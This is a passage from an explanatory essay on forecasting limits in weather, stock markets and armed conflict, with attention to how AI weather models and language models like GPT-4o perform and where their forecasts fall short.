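The result shows that such starting states exist, but not that a forecaster could have found them in time, because the method used the later weather to choose them. Similarly, someone who has recorded 20 steps of the logistic map can work backwards to a starting value that reproduces them, but only after the steps have happened. The 33 days of skill also extend only one day past the 32 days of weather the method used. In the 14-day version, the improvement continued further past the weather used, fading out near day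 30, but anyone who has seen those 14 days could issue a new forecast on day 14, which would be useful until about day 24.

The existence of a starting state that works still matters for the theory, because on a strict reading of the two-week limit there should be none. The adjustments were about as large as the normal errors in estimates of the atmosphere, and the starting state contained only 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to reproduce. Vonich and Hakim suggest that errors in small weather systems may affect the large ones less than theorists have assumed.

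Part of the gain, however, came from offsetting errors in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting states into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the average gain peaked at 21% four days ahead, when GraphCast's was 62%. Some of the Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. The models take different inputs, which explains some of the gap, but a perfect correction of the atmosphere's state should have helped both a great deal. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state, which is closer to something a forecaster could do in advance, cut the error by only 1 to 2%.

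### The missing butterfly effect

There is another reason to be cautious about using AI models to find how far ahead the weather can be predicted. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig gave six AI models starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a detailed physics-based model, a difference this small grew quickly around storms, its energy rising about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, and then spread to larger weather systems.

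None of the AI models consistently reproduced the rapid early growth of small-scale differences. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast early growth, so measuring the starting state more precisely could apparently extend their forecasts indefinitely. Others, including GraphCast, showed faster growth, but it came from numerical noise. In two models, the noise vanished when the researchers ran them on a different type of processor. Chen and colleagues then tested four AI models designed to produce ensembles, including ECMWF's own, and found that they also struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth.

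The physics-based model implied a limit of 12 to 13 days, by a stricter standard than the one Buizza and Leutbecher used. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more, and they cite Vonich and Hakim's work as the alternative view. The disagreement isn't settled. If GraphCast lacks the processes that destroy predictability, its behaviour is weak evidence about how predictable the real atmosphere is. But Vonich and Hakim's GraphCast forecasts matched real weather for a month, which a model that is merely too stable wouldn't do without help. Those forecasts used information from the later weather, though, and nobody has yet shown how much of the match this explains.

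The missing effect seems harmless for everyday forecasts, because real starting errors are about a thousand times larger than the ones in these tests, and AI models simulate the growth of large errors realistically. Selz and Craig allow for rare exceptions, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America or tropical cyclones moving into the middle latitudes, which can spoil forecasts far downstream.

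*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, August 2026) traces both the accuracy of AI weather models and their missing butterfly effect to coarse training data. The data leave out small, fast processes such as individual storm clouds. A network trained on such data learns the average effect of those processes on large weather systems, but not the rapid error growth they also cause.

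The researchers tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve identically designed networks on data with different amounts of detail. The networks trained on complete data showed rapid error growth much like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the networks trained on the coarsest data. With the coarsest data, the Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was about one-eighth of its true value, so by the horizon formula the network's own horizon was about eight times too long.

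Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. It has four networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Normally the longer steps cover most of the forecast period and the shorter ones cover the remaining hours. When the researchers ran each network by itself, forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour step but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour step, and small differences grew much faster with the shorter step. The 1-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, so its own errors also have more chances to build up, and this test alone can't separate the two causes. The simplified atmosphere helps separate them, because networks trained without the fast variables mostly kept their slow error growth even with the shortest time step.

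To judge how far ahead an AI model can forecast the weather, an assistant needs a record of how the model's past forecasts compared with the actual weather. It shouldn't infer a long range from agreement among the model's runs.

### What forecasts can support in 2026

The American Meteorological Society's *Weather Analysis and Forecasting* (2021) reports that single-valued forecasts are improving out to 10 days, with discernible skill out to 8 days for regions smaller than a continent. Beyond that, it supports probabilistic forecasts, mostly for large areas and longer periods.

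| Lead time | What a forecast can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | A temperature with a narrow range, the chance of rain on an afternoon, the track of a large storm | The exact place and hour of a thunderstorm |
| 10 days | A probability of rain, a wide temperature range, the chance of a cold or wet spell | A confident "dry" or "wet" for one afternoon |
| 20 days | A modest shift in the odds of a warm, cold, wet or dry week | A daily forecast much better than the historical record |
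| 45 days | The historical record, perhaps adjusted for El Niño or another slow influence | Any specific forecast for one date |

Weather apps often show more detail for 10 days ahead than the science supports. Penn State's course *Medium-Range Forecasting* warns that this detail hurts meteorology's credibility. It quotes an earlier version of the American Meteorological Society's statement, which said that forecasts of specific daily weather have no useful skill beyond eight days. An assistant with access to an ensemble forecast can still give a probability at this range, but should check whether the ensemble's spread is unusually wide that day.

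By 20 days ahead, most of the remaining skill is in forecasting averages rather than individual days. Suppose a slow influence makes every day of a month 1°C warmer than normal, while day-to-day weather adds random variation with a standard deviation of 4°C. Any one day then has a 60% chance of being warmer than normal. If the daily variations were independent, the average over a week would have a standard deviation of 4/√7, or about 1.5°C, and a 75% chance of being above normal. The 30-day average would have a 91% chance. Real weather is correlated from one day to the next, so averaging helps less than this, but it still helps because the daily variations partly cancel.

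The slow influences include the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical rain that travels eastward around the globe over one or two months. ECMWF's 2013 system could predict it about 27 days ahead. It could predict the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that shapes European weather, only about 13 days ahead, so a couple in Scotland can't assume that skill in the tropics will help them. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now rival physics-based ones in probabilistic forecasts out to about a month. But AI models can do worse on record-breaking extremes that their training data didn't contain, so an assistant should also check a physics-based forecast when a record is possible.

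An official forecast may extend to 45 days without being informative about a particular date. In 2015, ECMWF extended its monthly forecasts from 32 to 46 days and advised users to treat the extra days "with care" because only some aspects had shown skill. According to another ECMWF article, forecasts can go beyond two weeks if forecasters choose carefully which scales to predict.

El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that lasts for months, is the best-known reason to adjust a baseline this far ahead. ECMWF's first seasonal system forecast the 1997–98 El Niño six months in advance. But the ocean's temperature is much easier to predict than its effect on one garden. If an El Niño is under way and such events usually bring rain to the couple's region, the official outlook may slightly raise the chance of a wet month. The assistant can then say that the chance of rain on the wedding day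 is probably a little above the usual 30%.

### Why a horizon needs a date

The American Meteorological Society's 2015 statement on weather forecasting is now marked as replaced, and the 2021 version remains in force until December 2026 unless a new one supersedes it sooner. An assistant has probably learned from statements of many ages, and the old ones aren't always marked as outdated, so it could easily repeat a limit on prediction that forecasters have since passed.

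An AI advisor could also mix up figures that measure different things. Ten days, two weeks, 23 days and 33 days have all appeared as limits on weather forecasting, and each can be right for a different question. Ten days applies to a single forecast issued in advance, while 33 days comes from forecasts fitted to weather that had already happened.

When an assistant says how far ahead weather can be forecast, it should say what kind of forecast it means and how recent the evidence is. If a couple asks whether an afternoon six weeks away will be dry, it could say, "As of late 2026, forecasts can't tell you that so far ahead. You could check again about ten days before, but I'd rely more on the forecast in the last three days." If the assistant can look up current guidance, it should do so before quoting a limit from memory.

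This answer should change if a record of forecasts issued in advance shows that they beat the historical odds at longer lead times. A way of finding Vonich and Hakim's starting states in real time could produce such a record. Zhang and colleagues estimate that better starting data would add at most about five days to forecasts of ordinary mid-latitude weather, so a wedding six weeks away would still be far beyond the forecast horizon.

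## Markets, where prices already contain the forecasts

The couple planning a wedding can wait for a better forecast, because the weather on a given day becomes easier to predict as the day approaches. Waiting helps the investor less. The range of likely index levels narrows as the date approaches, but whether the index will rise or fall is even harder to predict a week ahead than 90 days ahead. The direction is hard to predict mainly because traders act on forecasts, rather than because of chaos. Whatever traders can foresee about a future price moves the price today.

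### Why known information is already in the price

Suppose a wheat contract will be worth 120 in three months if the harvest is poor and 80 if it is good, and traders think both outcomes are equally likely. If we ignore interest and risk, the contract trades at 100. If traders learned today that the harvest would be poor, they would buy until the price reached 120.

Now suppose a crop report is due next week. A bad report would raise the chance of a poor harvest to 75% and the price to 110, while a good one would lower them to 25% and 90. The two reports must be equally likely, or the traders' current estimate of 50% would be wrong. The average of next week's possible prices is therefore 100, which is today's price. Traders know that the price will move next week, but they can't predict the direction.

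The economist Paul Samuelson proved a general version of this in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015). If V is the final value and E_t means "the average expected at time t", the argument takes two lines:

today's price: P_t = E_t[V]

tomorrow's price, as expected today: E_t[P_(t+1)] = E_t[E_(t+1)[V]] = E_t[V] = P_t

The middle step holds because anyone who already expects to raise their estimate tomorrow should raise it now. Price changes are therefore uncorrelated with earlier ones. Samuelson also allowed for a constant average gain, which matters for stocks because investors want a reward for waiting and taking risks.

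Better measurement slightly extends how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted, but better information helps a trader in a market only while others lack it. Once all traders have it, today's price reflects it, and future price changes are as unpredictable as before.

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, and sorted tests of efficiency by the type of information. Weak-form tests check whether past prices help to predict returns, semi-strong tests check whether public news does, and strong-form tests check whether private knowledge does. If the weak form holds, an assistant can't predict returns from a price chart, and if the semi-strong form holds, it can't predict them from the news either. Fama found no important evidence against either form, though he called full efficiency an extreme hypothesis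 that he did not expect to be literally true.

The evidence that prices already contain the forecasts is strong for large, heavily traded stocks. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), Fama found in 1965 that past returns explained less than 1% of the variance in the returns of individual large US companies. Explaining 1% of the variance narrows a forecast range by only about 0.5%. Public news also gets into prices quickly. When 88 US companies announced that they would start paying dividends, their shares jumped by about 5% around the announcement, with no significant abnormal returns in the days afterwards. There are exceptions, notably that shares tend to keep drifting after companies announce their earnings.

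### Why research still pays

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) concluded in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that a market can't be perfectly efficient when information is costly. If prices already contained all information, nobody would earn anything by studying companies, so people would stop. Prices would then contain no information, and the first person to do some research would profit.

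In their model, traders can pay a cost c to learn part of an asset's future return, or pay nothing and learn what they can from the price. Random changes in supply also move the price, so it reveals the research only imperfectly. Traders keep switching to research until its advantage just covers its cost. At that point, if some traders do research and others don't, their equations give:

share of the research hidden from someone who sees only the price = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

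Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance in returns that research can explain divided by the variance it can't. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, the price leaves out about 10.5% of what the researchers know. Halving c, the cost of research, reduces that share to about 5.1%.

AI that reads company reports cheaply should therefore make prices more informative and leave each reader less to gain. Fama wrote in a 1991 sequel to his review that the strict version of his hypothesis requires the costs of information and trading to be zero.

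### The search for chaos in prices

In the 1980s, economists began to test whether price movements that look random come from a simple chaotic system. If so, a forecaster who found the system's rule could predict prices a short time ahead.

A 1991 book by Brock, LeBaron and Hsieh applied the BDS test, which looks for any pattern at all, to stock returns and exchange rates. Suppose the returns on two randomly chosen days are within half a percentage point of each other 40% of the time. If each day's return is independent of the others, then two randomly chosen two-day stretches should match on both days 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If they match much more often, the past contains some information about the future, but the test doesn't show whether the source is chaos or something else.

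In *Chaos and Nonlinear Forecastability in Economics and Finance*, LeBaron (1994) surveyed the tests and reported strong evidence that returns are not independent, but "no convincing evidence for chaotic dynamics". One study claimed to find chaos, but LeBaron doubted it because it used monthly data and lacked convincing simulations.

LeBaron also explained why chaos in prices would be hard to find even if it had once existed. To measure a Lyapunov exponent, a researcher needs forecasts that start out good and then get worse. Forecasts that good would be very profitable. Someone who knew only the direction of the pound against the dollar each week from 1974 to 1992 could have earned about 68% a year before costs. Traders who noticed such a pattern would weaken it by trading on it. The failure to find chaos in prices is therefore no reason to think they are easier to predict.

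### What is partly predictable

The main pattern in these tests was in the size of price moves. As LeBaron put it, return movements are very hard to forecast but their magnitudes are predictable. Turbulent weeks tend to cluster together, as do calm ones. Traders can't easily remove this pattern by buying or selling the index, because they can expect a large move without knowing its direction.

Returns over several years are also somewhat predictable. In figures reproduced by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the ratio of dividends to prices explained 15% of the variation in US stocks' excess returns (their returns above a safe interest rate) over one year, and 60% over five years. Returns tended to be higher after prices had been low relative to dividends. The Academy warned of statistical problems, because the ratio changes slowly and the record contains few separate five-year periods.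 Even if the one-year figure is right, it wouldn't help the investor much, because explaining 15% of the variance still leaves √0.85, or 92%, of the original uncertainty.

Predictable long-run returns don't by themselves show that markets are inefficient. Investors may demand a higher return in a recession, when they can least afford a loss, and prices must then be low enough for them to earn it. Researchers need a theory of what return investors should require to distinguish this from mispricing, so every test of efficiency also tests such a theory.

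| Quantity | What a forecaster can say |
|---|---|
| Direction over days or weeks | Little better than a coin toss |
| Level on a given date | Today's price plus a small average gain, with a wide range |
| Size of moves over the coming weeks | A useful forecast based on recent volatility |
| Average return over many years | A rough estimate, with some help from current prices |

### The 90-day question

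We can now answer the investor by assuming the index is at 100, with an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 16%. Volatility here is the standard deviation of the index's yearly return. Ninety days is about a quarter of a year.

1. The expected gain grows in proportion to time, so it is 8% ÷ 4, or 2%. The forecast centres on 102.
2. If price changes are uncorrelated, their variances add up. A quarter of a year has a quarter of the variance, and so half the standard deviation. That gives 16% ÷ 2, or about 8 points.
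3. On a bell curve, 80% of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. The 80% range is 102 ± 10.3, or roughly 92 to 112.
4. The index ends higher unless it finishes more than 2 points below the centre. Since 2 points is a quarter of a standard deviation, the chance of a rise is about 60%.

For an index at 5,000, the range is about 4,600 to 5,600. The point forecast of 102, or 5,100, carries very little information by comparison, because the index will end up more than 250 points away from it about half the time.

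The table shows how the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Expected annual return | Annual volatility | 80% range after 90 days | Chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 16% | 92 to 112 | 60% |
| 4% | 16% | 91 to 111 | 55% |
| 8% | 10% | 96 to 108 | 66% |
| 8% | 32% | 81 to 123 | 55% |

Halving the expected return barely moves the range, while doubling the volatility doubles its width. An assistant should therefore focus on estimating current volatility, which is also more predictable than the expected return. It can use recent price moves or option prices, which are higher when traders expect larger swings.

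The expected return is harder to estimate. With 16% volatility, even a century of data leaves a standard error of 1.6 percentage points in the average. Markets have also crashed more often than the bell curve implies, so an assistant that gives this range should add that a fall well below 92 is possible.

The 60% comes entirely from the average upward drift of stocks. For a single week, the same method gives about 53%. A tipster who is right about the 90-day direction 60% of the time has shown no skill, because they may be saying "up" every time.

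### What language models do with past returns

An assistant could do this calculation, but it may not when someone pastes in returns and asks for a forecast. Chen, Green and colleagues tested this, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2025).

In 1,283 contests on the website Forcerank, people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do over the next week. GPT-4o received the previous 12 weeks of returns for the same stocks, without names or dates, and ranked them too. It gave the latest week more than ten times as much weight as the week before. The human contestants also favoured recent returns, but they gave the latest week only about three times as much weight as the week before.

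Stocks that had recently done well tended to do slightly worse afterwards, so GPT-4o's rankings were negatively related to the stocks' later performance. The model's average stated confidence was 0.73, and adjusting for confidence didn't make the forecasts more accurate.

Several checks suggest that this was a general tendency. GPT-4o also extrapolated from price charts, and from the same numbers relabelled as changes in company cash flows. It did so too in simulated contests using returns from after its training data ended, so memorised prices are an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues also generated artificial market returns and asked GPT-4o whether the market would rise over the next six months. In some series, good months tended to follow good months, and in others they tended to follow bad ones. GPT-4o put almost the same weight on the latest month in both kinds, at 6.6 for the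 most persistent series and 5.9 for the most strongly reversing one.

The study also tested GPT-4o's forecast ranges. The model received up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and gave an expected return for the next month, along with a low and a high value. The actual return should have a one-in-ten chance of falling below the low value and the same chance of exceeding the high one. The results cover 485 usable forecasts for months between 1926 and 2023.

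| | GPT-4o | Past returns alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast for the next month (actual average: 1.12%) | 2.0% | 1.38% |
| Average width of the 80% range | 21.1 points | 24.8 points |
| Outcomes inside the range | 69.3% | 78.0% |

The method in the right-hand column requires no forecasting ability. It predicts the average of the past returns and uses their 10th and 90th percentiles as the range. Those ranges contained close to the intended 80% of outcomes, while GPT-4o's fell well short. More outcomes landed above GPT-4o's ranges (19.3%) than below them (11.4%), because individual stocks occasionally make very large gains and GPT-4o's ranges included too few of them.

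Company finance chiefs did much worse in an earlier survey, where only 36% of outcomes fell inside their 80% ranges. They forecast the whole market rather than single stocks, so the comparison is rough.

The optimism was worse over longer periods. GPT-4o's forecasts of the average monthly return over the next ten years averaged 4.11%, a rate that would turn $1,000 into about $125,000. Its forecasts were also 1.76 percentage points a month higher when it was given a bar chart of returns than when it was given a line chart of prices for the same stock.

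Chen and colleagues tried to fix these problems by telling GPT-4o to think step by step, apply a suitable model, or avoid human biases. They also gave it guidance based on research into the specific bias. In the market-direction test, this research-based guidance worked best, cutting the weight on the latest month from 9.17 to 6.21, but GPT-4o still extrapolated. With the range forecasts, none of the instructions removed the optimism or raised the upper limits enough. Asking for a probability for each band of returns, which makes people less optimistic, didn't help either.

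GPT-4o could explain these biases well when asked, so a good description of overconfidence is no evidence that an assistant avoids it. Having the assistant calculate percentiles from the data is a more promising remedy, since the simple historical range performed better than the range GPT-4o gave.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's assistants are much more capable. In the market-direction test, OpenAI's o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated similarly, but these models are also old by late-2026 standards. The 69% figure is therefore a reason to test the ranges current assistants give, but not a suitable estimate of how those assistants would do.

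### When millions of people get the same forecast

Stock prices are reflexive, meaning that they respond to forecasts about them. One investor who follows an assistant's advice won't move an index, but suppose the assistant tells millions of people that an index at 100 will reach 110 in 90 days, and enough of them buy to move it.

If the forecast rests on real information that other traders lack, the buying pushes the price up to nearly 110 at once. The first buyers profit, but most users pay almost 110 for something worth 110, so they gain almost nothing even though the forecast was right about the value.

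The buying might push the index to 104 even if the forecast has no basis. The rise would look like early confirmation and could attract more buyers. Traders who think the index is worth 100 would sell to them, and users who bought at 104 would lose money when the price fell back.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, more random trading makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it until prices are as informative as before. If the users' mistaken trades have the same effect as random ones, prices would regain their accuracy in the long run, but the users would bear the cost.

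People's mistakes partly cancel out when they differ, but everyone who gets the same forecast from one assistant will err in the same direction. Switching to a rival assistant may not help much, because the market forecasts of the other three models that Chen and colleagues tested had correlations of 0.67 to 0.74 with GPT-4o's. If every pair of models had a correlation of 0.7, the average forecast of a very large number of them would still swing about 84% as much as a single model's (√0.7 is about 0.84). Real assistants may vary more, since they can tailor answers to each user.

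These conclusions come from theory, not from observing users, but they point to an advantage of the 92-to-112 answer. It starts from the current price and adds only the ordinary return for holding stocks, so it gives nobody a new reason to buy or sell and would stay just as accurate after a million people had read it.

### Claims that AI can beat the market

Chen and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Lopez-Lira and Tang in 2023, in which GPT models successfully forecast daily stock returns from news headlines. These findings are compatible with Chen and colleagues' own results, because reading news is a different task from extending a list of numbers, and language models do it well. They also fit Grossman and Stiglitz's view that research earns a reward. But an advantage that lasts a day or so is little use to someone asking about 90 days from now, and it should shrink as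 more traders use the same tools.

Another weakness of tests on past data is that the model may have seen the later prices in training. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that language models memorise financial history. The most convincing tests therefore use forecasts recorded before the outcome.

In 2026, companies that build AI forecasters began to report large profits from real trading. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an article from that year, describes three such results:

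- FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances bets on some stocks rising against bets on others falling so that moves in the whole market largely cancel.
- The founder of Preseen said that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events.
- Preseen's bot also beat every human in Market Pulse, a finance tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus.

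The article's author believes the founders but acknowledges that the stock market result could be luck. The likelihood of that depends on the portfolio's risk and the length of the record, which the article doesn't give. A market-neutral portfolio chosen without skill, with an annual volatility of 20%, would gain 25% or more in about one year out of ten. With a volatility of 10%, it would do so less than once in a hundred years. The number of attempts also matters, because if a hundred unskilled funds had 20% volatility, about ten of them could report such a year.

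Brokerage statements could confirm FutureSearch's claim if they covered several years, included every portfolio the company had run, and showed returns after trading costs.

Luck is a much weaker explanation for the Kalshi profit. If every bet were fair, a gambler who started with $35 would end with $35 on average, whatever their betting strategy, so the chance of finishing with $2 million would be at most about 1 in 57,000. Kalshi's records could show whether the $35 was the only deposit and whether the company had other accounts that lost money. Even if the records confirm the founder's account, success on Kalshi wouldn't imply success in the stock market, where far more money is available to correct a wrong price. The Market Pulse result is public, but a single tournament involves a good deal of luck, so the useful evidence would be the same bot repeatedly finishing near the top.

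Preseen's founder said the AI could not multiply its money by as much again in the next seven months, because it had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were now competing for the rest. An assistant that gave everyone the same forecasts would use up such opportunities even faster. A trading firm's profits, even if genuine, therefore don't justify a confident 90-day forecast from a public assistant.

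## Conflict escalation, where cases are few and extremes dominate

The investor's 90-day range starts from a market price that already reflects what many traders know. An assistant usually has no such price when someone with family near a disputed border asks about the risk of conflict. It has the record of past clashes and this week's news, but neither shows clearly what the two governments will do next.

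### Why escalation is hard to forecast

Outbreaks of war are rare, so a forecaster has few comparable cases to learn from. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that 87% of monthly records for whole countries, and 99% of those for squares of land about 55 km across, show no conflict deaths. A model that uses these records is trained mostly on peaceful months and on only a few outbreaks, which may have little in common.

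Leaders also hide their intentions. On 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel struck Iran, news reports described both a huge American military build-up and progress in talks in Geneva. The build-up made sense both as preparation for war and as a bargaining tactic. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some of the apparent randomness of conflict may come from missing data, for example on what the key actors want. A spy could reduce that uncertainty if the leader has already decided what to do, but an assistant that reads only public news can't.

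The two sides also react to each other. Suppose each attack provokes r further attacks on average. One attack then leads to this many in total:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The total is 5 attacks if r is 0.8, 10 if r is 0.9, and 20 if r is 0.95. A forecaster who slightly misjudges how restrained the commanders are can be wrong about the scale of the fighting by a factor of two or four. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) describes a family of forecasting models built on a similar idea, in which deaths in one place make further violence nearby more likely.

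### Heavy tails and misleading averages

Chain reactions of this kind can produce a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. In symbols, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. A war can easily be a hundred times deadlier than the average clash, while nobody is twice as tall as the average person, since adult height is not heavy-tailed.

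Here is an invented record of 1,111 clashes in which a toll ten times larger is ten times rarer:

| Deaths in the clash | Number of clashes | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

The average is 36 deaths, although 90% of the clashes killed 10 people each. Without the deadliest clash, the average falls to 27. A record ten times as long, with the same pattern, would include a clash with 100,000 deaths and have an average of 45. With most kinds of data, the average settles as the record gets longer, but here it keeps rising.

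Real death tolls are also very uneven. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts conflict deaths by country from August 2024 to July 2025. Seventy-seven countries had at least one death. Ukraine had 57,166, more than three times the next highest figure, 17,427 for Israel and Palestine together.

An average can also hide a small chance of many deaths. In an example adapted from Hegre and colleagues, one forecast gives a 99% chance of no deaths next month and a 1% chance of 120. Another gives a 40% chance of none and a 60% chance of two. Both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first is a warning of a possible massacre. Giving the most likely number wouldn't show that risk either, because in the first forecast that number is zero.

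### The case for modest expectations

In *Predicting armed conflict*, published in *Science*, Cederman and Weidmann (2017) asked whether it was time to adjust expectations of conflict forecasting. They compared violence with other things people try to predict, such as earthquakes, and set out to debunk myths about the field while illustrating its substantial progress. Later forecasters cite the essay for several limits: geopolitical shifts can make old patterns a poor guide to new wars, data on the political and economic causes of conflict vary widely in quality, and death counts are mostly zeros with a few huge values.

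Forecasting projects have since shown that useful forecasts are still possible. Conflict tends to persist. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a "conflict trap", in which fighting drives away money and skilled workers, raising the risk of more fighting. The trap lasts longer after deadlier conflicts. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) tested a neural network that used only the times and places of past violence, with no political or economic data. It identified where violence would occur in Africa better than an established system that used much more data.

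The same reliance on past violence makes sudden changes hard to foresee. Mittermaier and colleagues found that their models were better at predicting where people would die than when. For one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, the model put the chance of no deaths above 99%, and then many people died. Schincariol's method starts by looking for places with deaths in the previous twelve months, so it can't forecast an outbreak somewhere that has been quiet for longer.

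The evidence on persistence is more useful for judging whether the border area is dangerous than whether this week's clash will become a war.

A longer test covered forecasts made in 2011 by a team led by the peace researcher Håvard Hegre. In *Can We Predict Armed Conflict*, Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021) compared them with the conflicts of 2010 to 2018 and judged them "meaningful and reasonably accurate". The forecasts did better on major conflicts than on low-level ones, and missed some broad regional shifts. Hegre was checking his own work, but the forecasts were public before most of the outcomes, so nobody could adjust them to fit. The result supports long-range forecasts of which countries are at risk, but not necessarily a three-month forecast for one clash, which depends much more on timing.

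### The VIEWS competitions

The Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University developed the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which has run two public forecasting competitions. In the first, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) report in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that a combination of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry.

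The competition's organisers have described the entries' success differently over time. Vesco and colleagues wrote that models could predict changes better than a baseline. Hegre and colleagues later wrote that a forecast of "no change" beat most entries on common measures. Both statements can be true, because a few entries did beat the no-change forecast and the ranking depends on the measure. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* criticised one of the competition's own scoring formulas for favouring forecasts close to no change.

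The 2023/24 challenge therefore required full forecast distributions. Thirteen teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast monthly deaths in conflicts involving a government from July 2024 to June 2025. They also made practice forecasts for 2018 to 2023, each based only on data available before the forecast year. The main score was the Brier score applied at every threshold, which Buizza and Leutbecher used for weather.

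Hegre and colleagues score two example forecasts, where a lower score is better. The first gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths. The second gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120.

| Outcome | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 0.1² × 101 = 1.01 | 0.5² × 120 = 30 |
| 101 deaths | 0.9² × 101 = 81.81 | 0.5² × 101 + 0.5² × 19 = 30 |

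If each outcome happens once, the second forecast scores better, with an average of 30 against 41.41. But if 101 deaths happen in one month out of ten, as the first forecast implies, the first forecast averages about 9 and scores much better. One deadly month can reverse the ranking, so a short test can favor the worse forecaster.

The hardest baseline for the teams to beat was Conflictology, which simply treats a country's last twelve monthly death tolls as the possible outcomes for each future month. Randahl and Vegelius (2024), in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models*, list the practice scores for whole countries:

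| Forecast | Average score, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|
| Best entry | 44.86 |
| Randahl and Vegelius's main entry | 45.90 |
| Conflictology | 49.36 |
| Zero deaths everywhere | 56.84 |
| Last month's deaths, with a narrow spread | 158.16 |

Only 6 of the 16 entries beat Conflictology, and the best improved on it by about 9%. Forecasters who know that extremes matter can still greatly overestimate them. Three entries had average scores above a million, which means they gave some probability to impossibly large death tolls.

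At the level of small squares in Africa and the Middle East, Mittermaier and colleagues' main model beat every baseline on this score in all six practice years. The margin, calculated from their published scores, varied greatly:

| Year | Average deaths per square per month | Improvement over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.14 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.12 | 5% |
| 2020 | 0.13 | 4% |
| 2021 | 0.94 | 0.4% |
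| 2022 | 1.14 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.22 | 4% |

Average deaths rose about sevenfold between 2020 and 2021, and the model's advantage over the baselines almost vanished. In the deadliest years, a few very high death tolls that neither the model nor the baselines predicted account for most of their scores. Mittermaier and colleagues argue that small differences in score can reflect sizeable differences in quality, because nearly all the squares are peaceful and easy to predict. Their simulations support this, but the results for 2021 and 2022 are still discouraging for someone worried about a sudden large war.

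The real forecasts were a harder test. In February 2025, more than halfway through the forecast year, PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading for both countries and small squares. Mittermaier and colleagues' models finished the year first among the teams' entries for small squares, but that ranking doesn't show whether they also overtook Conflictology. For whole countries, the evidence that elaborate models beat a twelve-month record comes from the practice years, and the February standings are evidence against that.

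VIEWS also publishes its own forecasts, and according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025), it correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024. For 2026 it forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, against 59,600 recorded so far in 2025, partly because it allowed for the possibility that the war would end. The forecast is an average over possible outcomes, so it can be a number that hardly anyone expects. If the war had an even chance of stopping at once or causing 56,600 battle deaths, the average would be 28,300.

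Iran was not among the ten countries that VIEWS forecast to be deadliest in 2026, and a major war began there in February. VIEWS could have assigned a real risk of war to Iran and still left it off the list, because a 5% chance of a war with 10,000 deaths adds only 500 to a country's average forecast, and the tenth country on the list had 1,200. A reader needs the full distribution to see such a risk.

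### Language models during the 2026 Middle East war

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses the same war to test how AI models reason about a crisis whose outcome they can't have learned in training. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions whose answers they could later check. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received only news published before each moment and gave a probability for each event.

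Li and colleagues scored each answer as 1 minus the gap between the probability and the outcome, so 1 is perfect and a constant answer of 50% scores 0.5. The averages were:

| Theme | Average score |
|---|---|
| Economic shocks, such as gas prices after Qatar halted production | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war and its first spread | 0.74 |
| New countries joining, nuclear sites and other thresholds | 0.67 |
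| Leadership and political signals | 0.67 |

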